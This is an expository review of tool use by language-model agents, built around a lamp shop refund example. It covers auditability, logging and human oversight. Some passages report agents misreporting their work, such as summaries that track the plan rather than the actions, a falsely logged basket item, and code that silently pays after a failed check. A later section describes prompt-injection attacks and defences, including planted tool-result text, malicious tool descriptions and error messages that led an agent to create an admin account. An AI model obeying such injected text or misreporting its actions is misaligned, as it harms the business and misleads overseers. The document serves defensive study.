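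Most of the workflow's mistakes also occur at this stage. Of the 158 errors that Zhang and colleagues traced at the four-digit level, 35 occurred because the search never found the right heading. In another 102, the right heading reached the stage with the legal notes and stayed on the shortlist, but the model ranked a different one above it. One misclassified product was a 1.75 mm plastic thread for 3D printers. The tariff classifies such threads by their form, but the workflow chose the code for the raw plastic. The paper's introduction uses almost the same product to explain why ordinary prompting fails. The fixed order of steps made the error easy to locate, but the choice between headings still depended on the model's judgement.

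The benchmark's answers may be wrong too, which makes the accuracy figures uncertain. Another language model and then a customs expert reviewed the 226 products on which the workflow and the benchmark disagreed. They sided with the workflow on 96 and with the benchmark on 34, judged that professionals could reasonably differ on 83, and found faulty product data for 13. Not counting the 96 and the 13 as errors raises accuracy to 81.5%, although the paper reports about 85.8%. The review could only raise the score, because it didn't look for mistakes that the workflow and the benchmark shared. It also conflicts with a check by Yang, Lan and colleagues, in which a senior expert reclassified a tenth of the products and disagreed with the benchmark on only 2% of them.

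### Mistakes and handovers

Accuracy alone can't settle the choice if one system refuses difficult cases and the other attempts everything. Suppose the lamp shop's fixed procedure covers 85% of refund requests, gets 98% of those right and passes the rest to a member of staff. A code policy attempts every request and gets 90% right. For 1,000 requests, the results are:

| | Right | Wrong | Passed to staff |
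|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | 833 | 17 | 150 |
| Code policy | 900 | 100 | 0 |

The code policy completes 67 more requests correctly but makes 83 more mistakes. Let *w* be the cost of a mistake and *h* the cost of a handover, and assume that staff always decide correctly. The fixed procedure then costs 17*w* + 150*h* and the code policy costs 100*w*. The fixed procedure is cheaper when 83*w* > 150*h*, or when a mistake costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a handover.

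If each handover costs $6 in staff time and each mistake loses $38.50 on a lamp, the fixed procedure costs about $1,555 and the code policy $3,850. If the job is instead to sort messages into folders, and each misfiled message costs $3 to correct, the fixed procedure costs $951 and the code policy $300. The same calculation applies to a program that a model generated once and the company then kept unchanged, as in *Compiled AI*.

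The threshold rises quickly as the code policy improves:

| Code policy's success rate | The fixed procedure is cheaper if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 handovers |
| 95% | 4.5 handovers |
| 98% | 50 handovers |

At 98.3% and above, the code policy makes no more mistakes than the fixed procedure and needs no staff, so it is at least as good by this measure. A shop that chose a script after comparing it with last year's models would have to repeat the comparison with this year's.

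The example also doesn't show where the mistakes occur. If the code policy gets 98% of the 850 routine requests right, as the script does, it makes 17 mistakes on those and the other 83 on the 150 unusual requests, of which it gets only 67 right. In that case, the script's whole advantage comes from handing the unusual requests to staff. The shop could get the same benefit by letting the code policy handle routine refunds and sending the others to staff.

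A script can recognise only the unusual requests its author thought of. A model might notice more, but it might also be confident and wrong. Human-written checks can help by testing whether the evidence for an answer exists. In Alibaba's system for Android crashes, if the workflow can't match a crash to a place in the source code, it passes the crash to a person instead of asking the model to guess which team is responsible. It also drafts a report only if it has found at least one code change that could have caused the crash. Qiu and colleagues report that the share of false reports fell from about 30% to 8%. When they removed the second check in a controlled run, the workflow attributed the crash to a file that did not exist.

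## Whether people can check what a code-writing agent did

Suppose the lamp shop's accountant finds a refund that broke the shop's rules. She will want to know which steps the agent took, why it took them, and whether anyone could have seen the problem coming. These are separate questions, and the answers depend on who wrote the tool policy and in what form:

| | Handcrafted policy | Structured tool calls | Code policy |
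|---|---|---|---|
| **Can a reviewer predict what will run?** | Yes, apart from the model's own answers | Only one request at a time | Only by reading each new program |
| **Can she reconstruct what ran?** | Yes, if the shop keeps the script's version and the tools' results | Yes, from the requests and results in the transcript | Only if the software logs the calls inside the program |
| **Can she understand why?** | The rules, but not the model's label | Only from the model's own explanation | The conditions, but not why the model chose them |

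A reviewer can see every possible sequence of steps in the shop's own script before any customer writes. Structured tool calls don't give her that overview, but the software can pause before each one, and a call like `issue_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=38.50)` is hard to misunderstand. A generated program shows all the steps at once, but it refers to the amount as `order["amount"]`, so she doesn't see the figure.

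Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, makes a similar distinction for self-driving laboratories, where software runs the experiments. He built a small remote-controlled instrument from a coloured light and a sensor, and had models operate it both through tools and through code they wrote. He argues that if someone has audited the tools, the user knows in principle what risks she is taking. For generated code, he recommends that a person read it before running it. He concedes that this may be impractical with hundreds of calls or very long code, that the user may lack the expertise, and that the work has to wait until she is available.

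A program's text may also not show everything the program does. In one of Kitchin's demonstrations, a model wrote a harmless-looking Python program that saved a second script to disk and then ran it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe the same problem with approval prompts. A user who approves the command `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that file contains. A sandbox that offers only the shop's four stubs avoids this problem. The reviewer then knows that a program can only look up orders, check eligibility, pay refunds and send emails, though she still can't tell from this whether it will pay the right customer.

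The reasons for a step are the hardest to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, cite earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. Code helps a little, because the line `if check["eligible"]` shows the condition the interpreter applied to the payment. It doesn't show why the model chose that condition or left out another.

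### How a program can hide a step

A reviewer who reads one generated program learns little about the next. If each program has a 1% chance of leaving out the eligibility check, a reviewer who reads 50 of them has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding nothing wrong. To show how much a model's output can vary, Kitchin asked the same question about fluid flow five times. Three answers were right, one was ten times too large and one was a hundred times too large. He notes that structured outputs and tool calls leave less room for such variation.

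What a program does also depends on data the reviewer hasn't seen. The search for cracked lamps prints an order if `order["batch"] == "7714"`. The reviewer can't tell from this line whether the program will find three orders or 300, or whether it will miss some recorded as "7714-B". A human-written search has the same weakness, but its author has usually tried it on old orders.

After the run, the transcript may contain only the program and its last line of output, `Refunded 38.5`. The program held the result of the eligibility check in a variable, which kept it out of the model's context but also meant it was lost when the program ended.

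Error handling can hide a failed step completely. Programmers often wrap a risky line in a `try` block, which tells Python what to do if the line fails. A model might write the refund like this:

```python
order = get_order(order_id="A-1042")
try:
    check = check_eligibility(order_id="A-1042")
    eligible = check["eligible"]
except Exception:
    eligible = True        # don't keep the customer waiting
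if eligible:
    issue_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=order["amount"])
    send_email(to=order["email"], template="refund_sent")
    print("Refunded", order["amount"])
```

If the eligibility service is down, the program issues the refund anyway and prints the same line as for an eligible order. `except Exception` also catches errors caused by bugs in the program. If the model had written `check["is_eligible"]` in the fourth line, the missing field would raise an error, the program would set `eligible` to true, and every customer would get a refund.

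With structured tool calls, the error from `check_eligibility` would have appeared in the transcript. The model might still have paid, but the accountant could have seen that it had paid after a failed check. A person could make the same mistake in a handwritten script, but would only have to fix it once.

### Calls that didn't matter to the answer

Even a complete list of tool calls can mislead. In the circle-and-square chain tested by Patel and colleagues, the script called the circumference tool but used its own calculation for the next call. An auditor with only the list would see the right tools in the right order and assume the second call used the first one's result. The refund program could do the same by calling `check_eligibility` and then deciding by the age of the order instead.

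In another test, models were asked to look up the populations of a list of countries and name the three most populous. They frequently gave the right answer from memory without making any lookup calls, and the scorer accepted it. Patel and colleagues therefore used the number of lookups, rather than the final answer, as their main measure.

The test tools were stubs that only echoed their arguments, which encouraged both kinds of behaviour. A model using JSON calls would also have had to work out the circumference itself, but it would have left no code to inspect, so the script is the better record. Similarly, a stub that echoes a country's name could not supply its population. The models had the stubs' source code in their prompt and may have noticed that the stubs only echoed their arguments, although the one stub printed in full passes its call to another function, which would have hidden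 this.

The trial therefore can't show how often models would ignore or skip tools that return real data. Models do sometimes skip tools. Kimi, for example, checked business customers correctly with fewer than half of the expected tools. One way to detect this is to ask about things no model can have memorised. A task in the trial by Patel and colleagues asked about invented countries such as Zorbania and Keltross.

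### The case for code as the clearer record

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of agents that work through code, that code helps with checking. Unlike reasoning in ordinary language, they write, a program is executable, so its outcome can be verified. It is also inspectable, because it exposes intermediate steps that software can read and store, and stateful, because it keeps a lasting record of the task's progress.

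The search for cracked lamps supports them. With structured tool calls, the transcript would contain all 400 orders, but the model would have compared each one with the batch number internally. To check its work, a reviewer would have to repeat 400 comparisons. With code, she reads one `if` statement and can rerun it on the same orders. Software can also analyse a program before it runs, which it can't do for a choice that a model has yet to make. For example, it can find any path that reaches `issue_refund` without passing `check_eligibility`.

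Much of the disagreement about auditability therefore comes from comparing model-written code with different alternatives. A new program for every customer is harder to audit than one reviewed script, but it may well be easier to audit than fifty decisions made one at a time by a model, with no record of the reasons.

Fu and colleagues also warn that running code can create a false sense of correctness. Passing tests shows only that a program passes those particular tests, but an agent may become overconfident after seeing them pass. They suggest attaching to every accepted action a list of the checks that software ran, the assumptions behind them, the untested parts and the remaining risks. In a related study described by Megagon, an AI research lab, access to tools such as a code interpreter raised the accuracy of models' final answers by up to 19.3 points, but models without tools won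 up to 41.5% more often in paired comparisons of the reasoning. Megagon attributes this to models using the tools' outputs as shortcuts, which produces answers that look correct but lack a solid justification.

### Putting a price on opacity

Some steps are easier to inspect than others, whoever chooses their order. Zhang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *It's LIT!*, tried to make models prefer the easy ones. Their framework, LIT (short for "LLMs with Inspectable Tools"), gives every tool a cost with three parts: how unreliable it is across different inputs, how hard it is to debug, and how complicated its arguments are. The model proposes up to four ways to solve a problem, adds up the cost of each and carries out the cheapest, with an instruction not to sacrifice accuracy. These are some of the costs:

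| Tool | Cost |
|---|---|
| Calculator | 2 |
| Loading a database | 3 |
| Python code | √lines × packages (counting at least one package) |
| Text classifier, logistic regression | 7 |
| Text classifier, BERT (an early neural language model) | 20 |
| Asking the language model itself | 30 |

A nine-line program therefore gets a penalty of 3 if it uses one package and 9 if it uses three. When asked whether a conference would select a paper for an oral presentation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the BERT classifier without LIT and logistic regression with it. Logistic regression was about as accurate, and a person can read its weights.

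The researchers tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 13 types of question about patents and research papers. Of the 65 combinations, LIT's solutions had similar or better cost in 61 and similar or better performance in 48, with worse performance in the other 17. On questions of medium difficulty, GPT-4's average cost fell from 25.1 to 13.5 and its score from 0.35 to 0.31. On the hardest questions, its cost hardly changed because no inspectable tool could answer them. In one example, a model with LIT forecast patent acceptance rates by averaging earlier years instead of fitting a statistical forecasting model. Both methods gave nearly worthless forecasts, but a reader of the code could see why the average had failed.

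These results show that models respond to such costs, but not that people find the lower-cost solutions easier to check, because the researchers set the costs themselves and used them to measure inspectability. The formula for code also has a serious flaw for work like the lamp shop's. The shop's original nine-line refund program has a cost of 3. Removing the eligibility check and the branch for refusals shortens it to four lines and lowers its cost to 2, so LIT would rate the more dangerous program as more inspectable. A shop could correct this by adding a large cost for any payment made without a check, but it would have to think of that rule first.

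### What a useful log contains

Most of what a generated program hides is easy to recover if the software records it at the right place. Every tool call passes through a stub, so the software behind the stubs can write down each call and its result, whatever the program prints. For the refund with the `try` block, such a log might read:

```text
Request 5512, program 7f3a, model, prompt and stub versions
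1  get_order(order_id="A-1042")                   {"amount": 38.5, ...}
2  check_eligibility(order_id="A-1042")           TimeoutError
3  issue_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=38.5)   {"status": "paid"}
4  send_email(to="kim@example.com", ...)          {"status": "sent"}
Printed: Refunded 38.5
```

The second line shows what the program hid. A short script could search the logs every night for refunds that don't follow a result of `"eligible": true`. It would catch the timeout and also the wrong field name, which would appear in the log as a result of false followed by a payment. The log has to be kept outside the sandbox so that the generated program can't change it.

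Checking what an agent did takes more than a record of its calls and results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, lists the tool, its schema, the arguments, the result and whatever later used that result. The last item would have exposed the problem in the circle-and-square example, since nothing used the output of the circumference tool. In a code policy, the program itself shows where each value went, so the shop should store the exact text of every program it runs. It should also store any exceptions the program raised, because some never pass through a stub.

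The version numbers matter because the tools and models change. If the shop renamed a field last week, the accountant needs to know which version of the stub the program used. Kitchin notes that companies may retire a model within a few years, after which nobody can use it to write the program again. The accountant can still find out what happened by running the stored program with the stored results in place of the real tools. This makes no real payments, and the program will take the same path as long as the log also includes anything else it depended on, such as the date or a random number.

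For decisions that involve people, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for a chronological record that reveals tampering and links the technical details to whoever approved them. Fu and colleagues would also record what evidence the approver saw and which risks the software flagged. A complete log can weaken privacy because it stores details, such as customers' phone numbers, that a program may have kept away from the model. The shop therefore has to limit who can read the log and for how long.

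An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for its log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the final messages of coding agents with the logs of 5,851 real sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A model asked to reconstruct the kinds of actions from the message alone recovered about a fifth of the log. These omissions don't make the messages dishonest, since any summary has to leave things out. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

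Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were false, but they drew no conclusion from the measure because the model that judged the claims often disagreed with a human check. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36. This is a reason for caution about having a model audit the logs, at least with the small model they used, Claude Haiku 4.5.

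### How well people review

All of this assumes that someone checks what the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do. 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code, but 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the amount agents produce. 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

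Developers who read code carefully also weren't clearly more careful about approving the actions that agents ask permission for, such as running a command or opening a file that contains passwords. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, and chance could explain the difference. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to look less closely. Wu and colleagues did not recruit a representative sample, and they relied on developers' own accounts, though people seem unlikely to exaggerate their carelessness.

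Review records suggest that software now does much of the checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. Among agents' requests with a recorded review, 57.6% had comments only from other agents, 8.1% only from people, and the rest from both. Among people's reviewed requests, 52.9% had comments only from agents and 25.2% only from people. People therefore commented on 42% of the reviewed requests from agents and 47% of those from people, a smaller gap than the human-only figures suggest. Some people may also have read the code without commenting.

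Labelling code as model-written may not make reviewers examine it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code, some of it labelled as model-written. The reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but scrutinised it no differently. People had written all the code, so the experiment measured the effect of the label, not whether reviewers can find models' mistakes.

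Vendors often recommend that a person approve each sensitive action, which ought to be easier than reading a program. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Nearly all 34 people allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32%, which is still far too high for payments.

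Fewer interruptions did not make people stricter. A second group in Yan's experiment set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them. The assistant was spending no real money, which may have made everyone more willing to approve its actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make such decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. It also found that showing people more information doesn't always make oversight easier.

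Better displays may even make people too confident. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with twelve participants each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people supervised the agent while it worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping basket, and the participant believed it although the basket contained only two.

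For the last study, the team designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a tidy program could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

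Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of a program instead of its text. They analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Inadequate or missing review by the user contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt said too little about what the command would do. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent work but holds back its changes until the user has seen a list of the files it has altered, deleted or renamed. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see this information noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the side effects looked to the agent like part of the task, so a person would still have to notice them on the list.

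The lamp shop can't reverse a payment as easily as a file system can discard a change, but it could hold refunds in a queue before any money moves. Staff could judge an entry such as "A-1042, $38.50, eligibility check failed" in a few seconds, without reading any Python. The software would have to fill in the entry from the log, because a model-written program that suppresses a failed check would also leave it out of its own report.

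## Attacks on code-writing agents and rules that limit them

A dishonest customer could add instructions for the agent to her complaint in the shop's contact form, such as to refund her last ten orders as well. This is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in data that a model reads so that the model will follow them. The instructions can also arrive in a tool's result, for example in a delivery note, a product review or a web page.

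Such text can't add a step to the shop's own script, which checks eligibility before every payment whatever the message contains. An attacker could still corrupt a value, for example by changing the amount in the order record, and the script would then pass the wrong amount to `issue_refund`.

An agent that makes structured tool calls reads each result before choosing the next call, so text in any result could lead it to make an extra call. A model-written program is safer in this respect, because text that arrives while it runs can't change its code. But anything the model reads before writing the program can influence every line, including the customer's message, a tool's description, and printed results or error messages from earlier programs. And if the program builds a database query from a tool's result, text in that result can become part of the query. The program runs with all the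 agent's permissions.

### Two small studies of attacks

Felendler and colleagues, who had found that code saves tokens and time, also analysed its security and listed sixteen classes of attack. Some are ways to influence the program, and others are kinds of damage a hijacked program can do, such as leaking data. They tested four classes on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with a mock database of people and the doors they may open. In each test the user asked an ordinary question, and the attacker controlled one part of the tool server.

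Two of the attacks worked against both structured calls and code. In one, misleading text in a file about the tools made the agent reverse a condition, so it looked for people who could not open a door instead of those who could. In the other, a tool's description prescribed a sequence of calls that could never succeed, and the agent kept retrying it.

The other two attacks worked only against agents that write code. In one, a tool returned the wrong person's passkey, and the agent's program used it to look up which doors that person could open. In the last test, a tool raised an error with instructions hidden in the message. The agent read the message to repair its program, and the new program created an administrator account with access to every door.

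These two attacks may not depend on code. An agent that makes structured calls, or a handwritten script, would receive the same wrong passkey and have no obvious way to tell whose it was. The agent would also read the error message and could respond by creating the account. Felendler and colleagues say that the traditional design treats error messages only as feedback, but they give no success rates or numbers of trials, so readers can't tell how reliably that design resisted attack.

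Rai measured attack success rates in a pilot with Qwen3.8-27B, using 108 runs for each design. Text planted in tool results led the agent to carry out the attack in 14.8% of runs with JSON and 9.3% with code. The difference is six runs and could easily be due to chance, especially because all the runs came from six tasks. Rai wrote the attacks himself, and only one style of planted text worked.

None of the attacks succeeded when a small model picked the tools beforehand. The agent then had only two or three tools on average, and these usually didn't include the ones the attacker needed. But an attacker can target the model that picks the tools. Rai added a malicious tool whose description contained an instruction to select it for every task, and a general language model picked it in all 39 tasks, though two milder descriptions never worked.

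Felendler and colleagues show that attacks on generated code are possible, and Rai finds no sign that they succeed more often than attacks on JSON calls, but neither study establishes which format is safer. The studies also assumed different attackers. One controlled part of the tool server, while the other could only plant text in the results.

The choice of model may matter more than the format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on 949 attacked tasks per model. Without a special defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of the tasks with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Felendler and colleagues had also used GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these results don't show immunity, because in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods got past every leading model tested.

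Among small models, the more capable ones can be more vulnerable. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 7% of cases with Qwen3-1.7B and 30% with Qwen3-32B. This may be because the smallest models often fail at tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

### What a sandbox stops

A strict sandbox keeps a hijacked program away from the shop's other files and the open internet. Felendler and colleagues list attempts to break out of the sandbox but did not test any. The attacks they tested did not need to break out. For example, the program that created the administrator account used only tools the agent had permission to use.

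The lamp shop has the same problem. A hijacked program could use the permitted stubs to refund orders that don't qualify, or to look up a customer's details and email them to the attacker. The sandbox can't block these tools completely without stopping the agent from doing its job.

Felendler and colleagues therefore add checks before and after the run. Software scans each program for dangerous commands, and a separate model looks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, results and error messages. These defences stopped all four attacks in every trial, but the team did not test them against attackers who know about the defences. The separate model also reads the attacker's text, so it might follow the instructions in it.

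### A rule for refunds

The shop can instead put a rule where every call leaves the sandbox. Its software receives the same request there whether the model wrote JSON or a program, so one rule covers both, as well as the handwritten script. For refunds, the rule might be:

```python
def allow_refund(claim, order_id, amount):
    order = shop_records[order_id]
    left = order["paid"] - order["refunded"]
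    return (order_id == claim["order_id"]
            and refund_rules_allow(order)
            and 0 < amount <= left)
```

The software runs this function before every payment. It takes the order number from the customer's form and everything else from the shop's own records, so the model can't supply a false value. If the customer paid $38.50 for one lamp on order A-1042 and qualifies for a refund, the rule has these effects:

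| Requested refund | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $38.50 on A-1042 | Allowed | All conditions hold |
| $3,850 on A-1042 | Blocked | She paid only $38.50 |
| $38.50 on A-1042 again | Blocked | Nothing is left to refund |
| $52 on another of her orders | Blocked | The form is about A-1042 |

The rule applies the shop's conditions again, so it no longer matters much if a generated program leaves out `check_eligibility`. The rule also stops the program that contains the silent error `if check:`, which would have paid every customer.

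Some wrong payments still satisfy all the conditions. If a customer bought two lamps and only one broke, the rule allows a refund for both. It also allows a refund for a lamp that never broke, if the customer's story meets the shop's conditions. A blocked call can also stop a program halfway, so a program that emails the customer before it pays might promise a refund that the rule then blocks.

The rule also works only for requests about a single order. When the manager wants to refund everyone who received a cracked lamp from batch 7714, there is no single order number to compare, so the shop would need another rule, such as one that allows refunds only for orders from that batch.

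### Checking calls with a logic solver

An airline has many more rules than the lamp shop, and they affect one another. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translated an airline's rules into logical formulas and checked tool calls against them with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks, 13 tools and 1,242 words of rules on topics such as cancellations and compensation.

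The agent ran on GPT-4.1. Before a restricted call, a second model, GPT-4o, extracted the relevant facts from the conversation, such as when the customer had booked. Z3 then checked whether all the rules could be satisfied given those facts and the proposed call. If not, the software blocked the call and showed the agent which conditions conflicted. The agent could revise its plan up to three times.

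With the checks, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Task success was about the same overall but more consistent. The chance of solving a task four times in a row was 26% lower than the chance of solving it once, compared with 40% lower without the checks.

The remaining 29% is high for a system meant to enforce rules. Some of these calls may have broken no rule but been wrong for the customer. Others may have passed because GPT-4o misread the conversation. Missing facts are also a risk, because Z3 approves a call if any value of an unknown fact would satisfy the rules.

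Writing the formulas was also harder than it looks. Suppose the lamp shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. It is natural to write this as

within_30_days → refund_allowed

But this formula says nothing about a lamp bought a year ago. Z3 can set `refund_allowed` to true without contradicting it, and the refund goes through. To block that refund, the shop needs the reverse:

refund_allowed → within_30_days

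Winston and colleagues found this mistake in an automatic translation of the airline's rule on cancelling within 24 hours. When they asked a model directly to write the formulas, they got syntax errors and incomplete rules. A specialised tool from Amazon covered about 95% of the rules, as judged by a model, but left many of them too loose. People then repaired the formulas, partly by running the benchmark to see what went wrong, so the checks might work less well on new tasks.

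This trial had no attackers, and the agent made structured calls. With a code policy, the conversation would lack most of the facts, so the checker would have to get them from a log or the company's records. This would be an improvement where records exist, because no model could then misread the facts.

### Unsafe combinations and unsafe tools

Tool calls that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. The refund agent has to look up orders and send emails, but it should not email one customer's details to somebody else. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) covers such combinations with rules that use facts about the tools, the task and the earlier steps. The rules can block a network request after the agent has read private data, even if they would allow each step by itself.

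ToolGuardian made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, eight of which had several steps. This is weak evidence, since Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules. Ordinary Python checks and a language model also got all 20 right when they had the complete rules, so the logic language that ToolGuardian uses made no difference to accuracy. But accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules on combinations and on tools that behave differently from their descriptions.

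ToolGuardian also examines tools before an agent may use them. A sandbox around the generated program does not protect against a malicious tool, because the tool runs outside it. The test set had eight ordinary tools and eight malicious copies with unchanged descriptions. Using only the descriptions, the system classified half of the 16 correctly. With evidence of what the tools did in test runs, it got 14 right. Analysing the source code as well helped it catch one more malicious tool but made it reject two harmless ones.

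### Rules that a model writes

The lamp shop knows what its refund agent is for. The developer of a general assistant can't know what a user will ask next, so it is much harder to write the rules in advance. A money transfer is right if the user wants to refund someone who paid her last week, and theft if she only asked for a summary of her inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, therefore had a model write new rules for every request. For the refund, a simplified rule might read:

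```text
list_transactions@past
  . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me_last_week),
               amount=PREDICATE(same_amount))
```

The dot means "then", and `@past` saves the list of transactions. The model also writes the two predicates, which are short Python functions that compare the proposed payment with the saved list. Ordinary software checks every call against the rule. The model writes the rule from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads any outside data, so text in a transaction can't change it. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, Sapien writes rules for the tasks after the agent has fetched the page.

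To test Sapien's rules, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and could make any call the rules allowed. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, the rules prevented 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools prevented 83% to 87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, where tasks are longer and the attacks misuse tools that the task requires. The rules prevented 62% to 85% of attacks there, and the list prevented 22% to 35%.

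The agents completed nearly as many tasks with the rules as without them. With the rules, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and 43 instead of 45 of 80 tasks sampled from Toolathlon. The main drawback is the time needed to write the rules, which was 43 to 100 seconds for an AgentDojo task.

Most of the remaining attacks used the correct recipient and tool but worked through the content of a message or file. Some worked because the model had written a rule that was too loose, such as one that allowed changes anywhere in a folder. The rules could also be too strict. One failed because it checked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

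Sapien can't evaluate a tool that runs any Python program, because its rules compare arguments and this tool's argument is a whole program. The team disabled such a tool in its tests. Similar rules could still work for an agent that writes code if they applied to each call the program makes through its stubs instead of to the program's text.

Sapien also relies on the request coming from someone the agent should obey, but the lamp shop's requests come from its customers. If a model wrote the rules after reading a message from the contact form, a dishonest customer could influence them directly, so the shop would do better to write its own.

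The method also depends on a capable model. Xu and colleagues tested an earlier system, Progent, in which the agent's own model writes permission rules and updates them after each call. They used 15 freely downloadable models, 13 of them with at most 12 billion parameters. The rules let through 676 of 13,935 attacks, including at least one on each of 14 models. The rules were also too strict, and success on normal tasks fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Unlike Sapien, Progent lets the model revise its rules after it has read outside data, so weak models may not be the only cause of these failures.

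Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the tools' descriptions by a fixed method. The agent must commit to every change it wants to make before it reads any data, and every recipient, amount and object must appear in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. Both requirements were necessary. In a test on eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the agent could add changes after reading data, because an attacker could reuse values from the request.

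This security made agents less useful, and those with CapLite completed only 28.1% of normal tasks. They can't write loops or branches that depend on what they find, so they couldn't do the search for cracked lamps. Even the ordinary refund would need an extra step. The customer's message gives the order number but not the price, so under CapLite she would have to confirm the $38.50.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows loops and branches but still prevents outside text from adding a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that it divides the work between two models. One receives only the trusted request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. The other reads untrusted text and answers questions about it but can't call tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and applies fixed security policies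 to each tool call. A policy might prevent the program from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

Suppose the shop's manager asks such an agent to handle a claim. Somewhat simplified, the program might be:

```python
message = read_message(claim_id)
broken = ask_reader("How many lamps arrived broken?", message)
check = check_eligibility(order_id)
if check["eligible"] and broken > 0:
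    issue_refund(order_id, broken * price)
else:
    send_email(email, "refund_refused")
```

The model that wrote this program never receives the customer's message. The message might make the second model return 2 instead of 1, which would double the refund, or send the program into the other branch. But it can't make the program refund a different order, because no line does that. As with the shop's handwritten script, an attacker can now corrupt a value but can't add a step.

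In tests by Xu and colleagues, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against agents using the CaMeL defence, compared with 2,322 without a defence. Of those 20, 17 were on one small model. With CaMeL, success on normal tasks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and the agents used more than three times as many tokens.

Much of the loss came from programs that didn't run. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a working program, even though the model could try up to ten repairs. The figure was 68% for Granite-4.2-8B, because it returned no code. Within the Gemma-4 family, it fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. In these tests, syntax errors and similar faults could determine whether the defence was usable, though they may be only a minor nuisance with leading models.

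Stronger models lose less task success when they use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, in teams where one agent delegates work to others. They switched off the security policies, so their results show only the effect of separating the program from the data. Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

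Most of the failed tasks needed a step that the agent could identify only after seeing some data. An ordinary agent can add such a step at that point, but a CaMeL program must already contain it. The team also had to describe what every tool returns, which two of Rai's three models also needed in their stubs.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover from one agent to another. In one case, an agent copied text from a website into its instructions for a second agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues passed instructions and data separately. No attack succeeded after that, and task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

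The interpreter has a weakness of its own, which Peters-Gill and colleagues describe from work by Garby and colleagues. Consider these lines:

```python
urgent = False
if "today" in message:
    urgent = True
```

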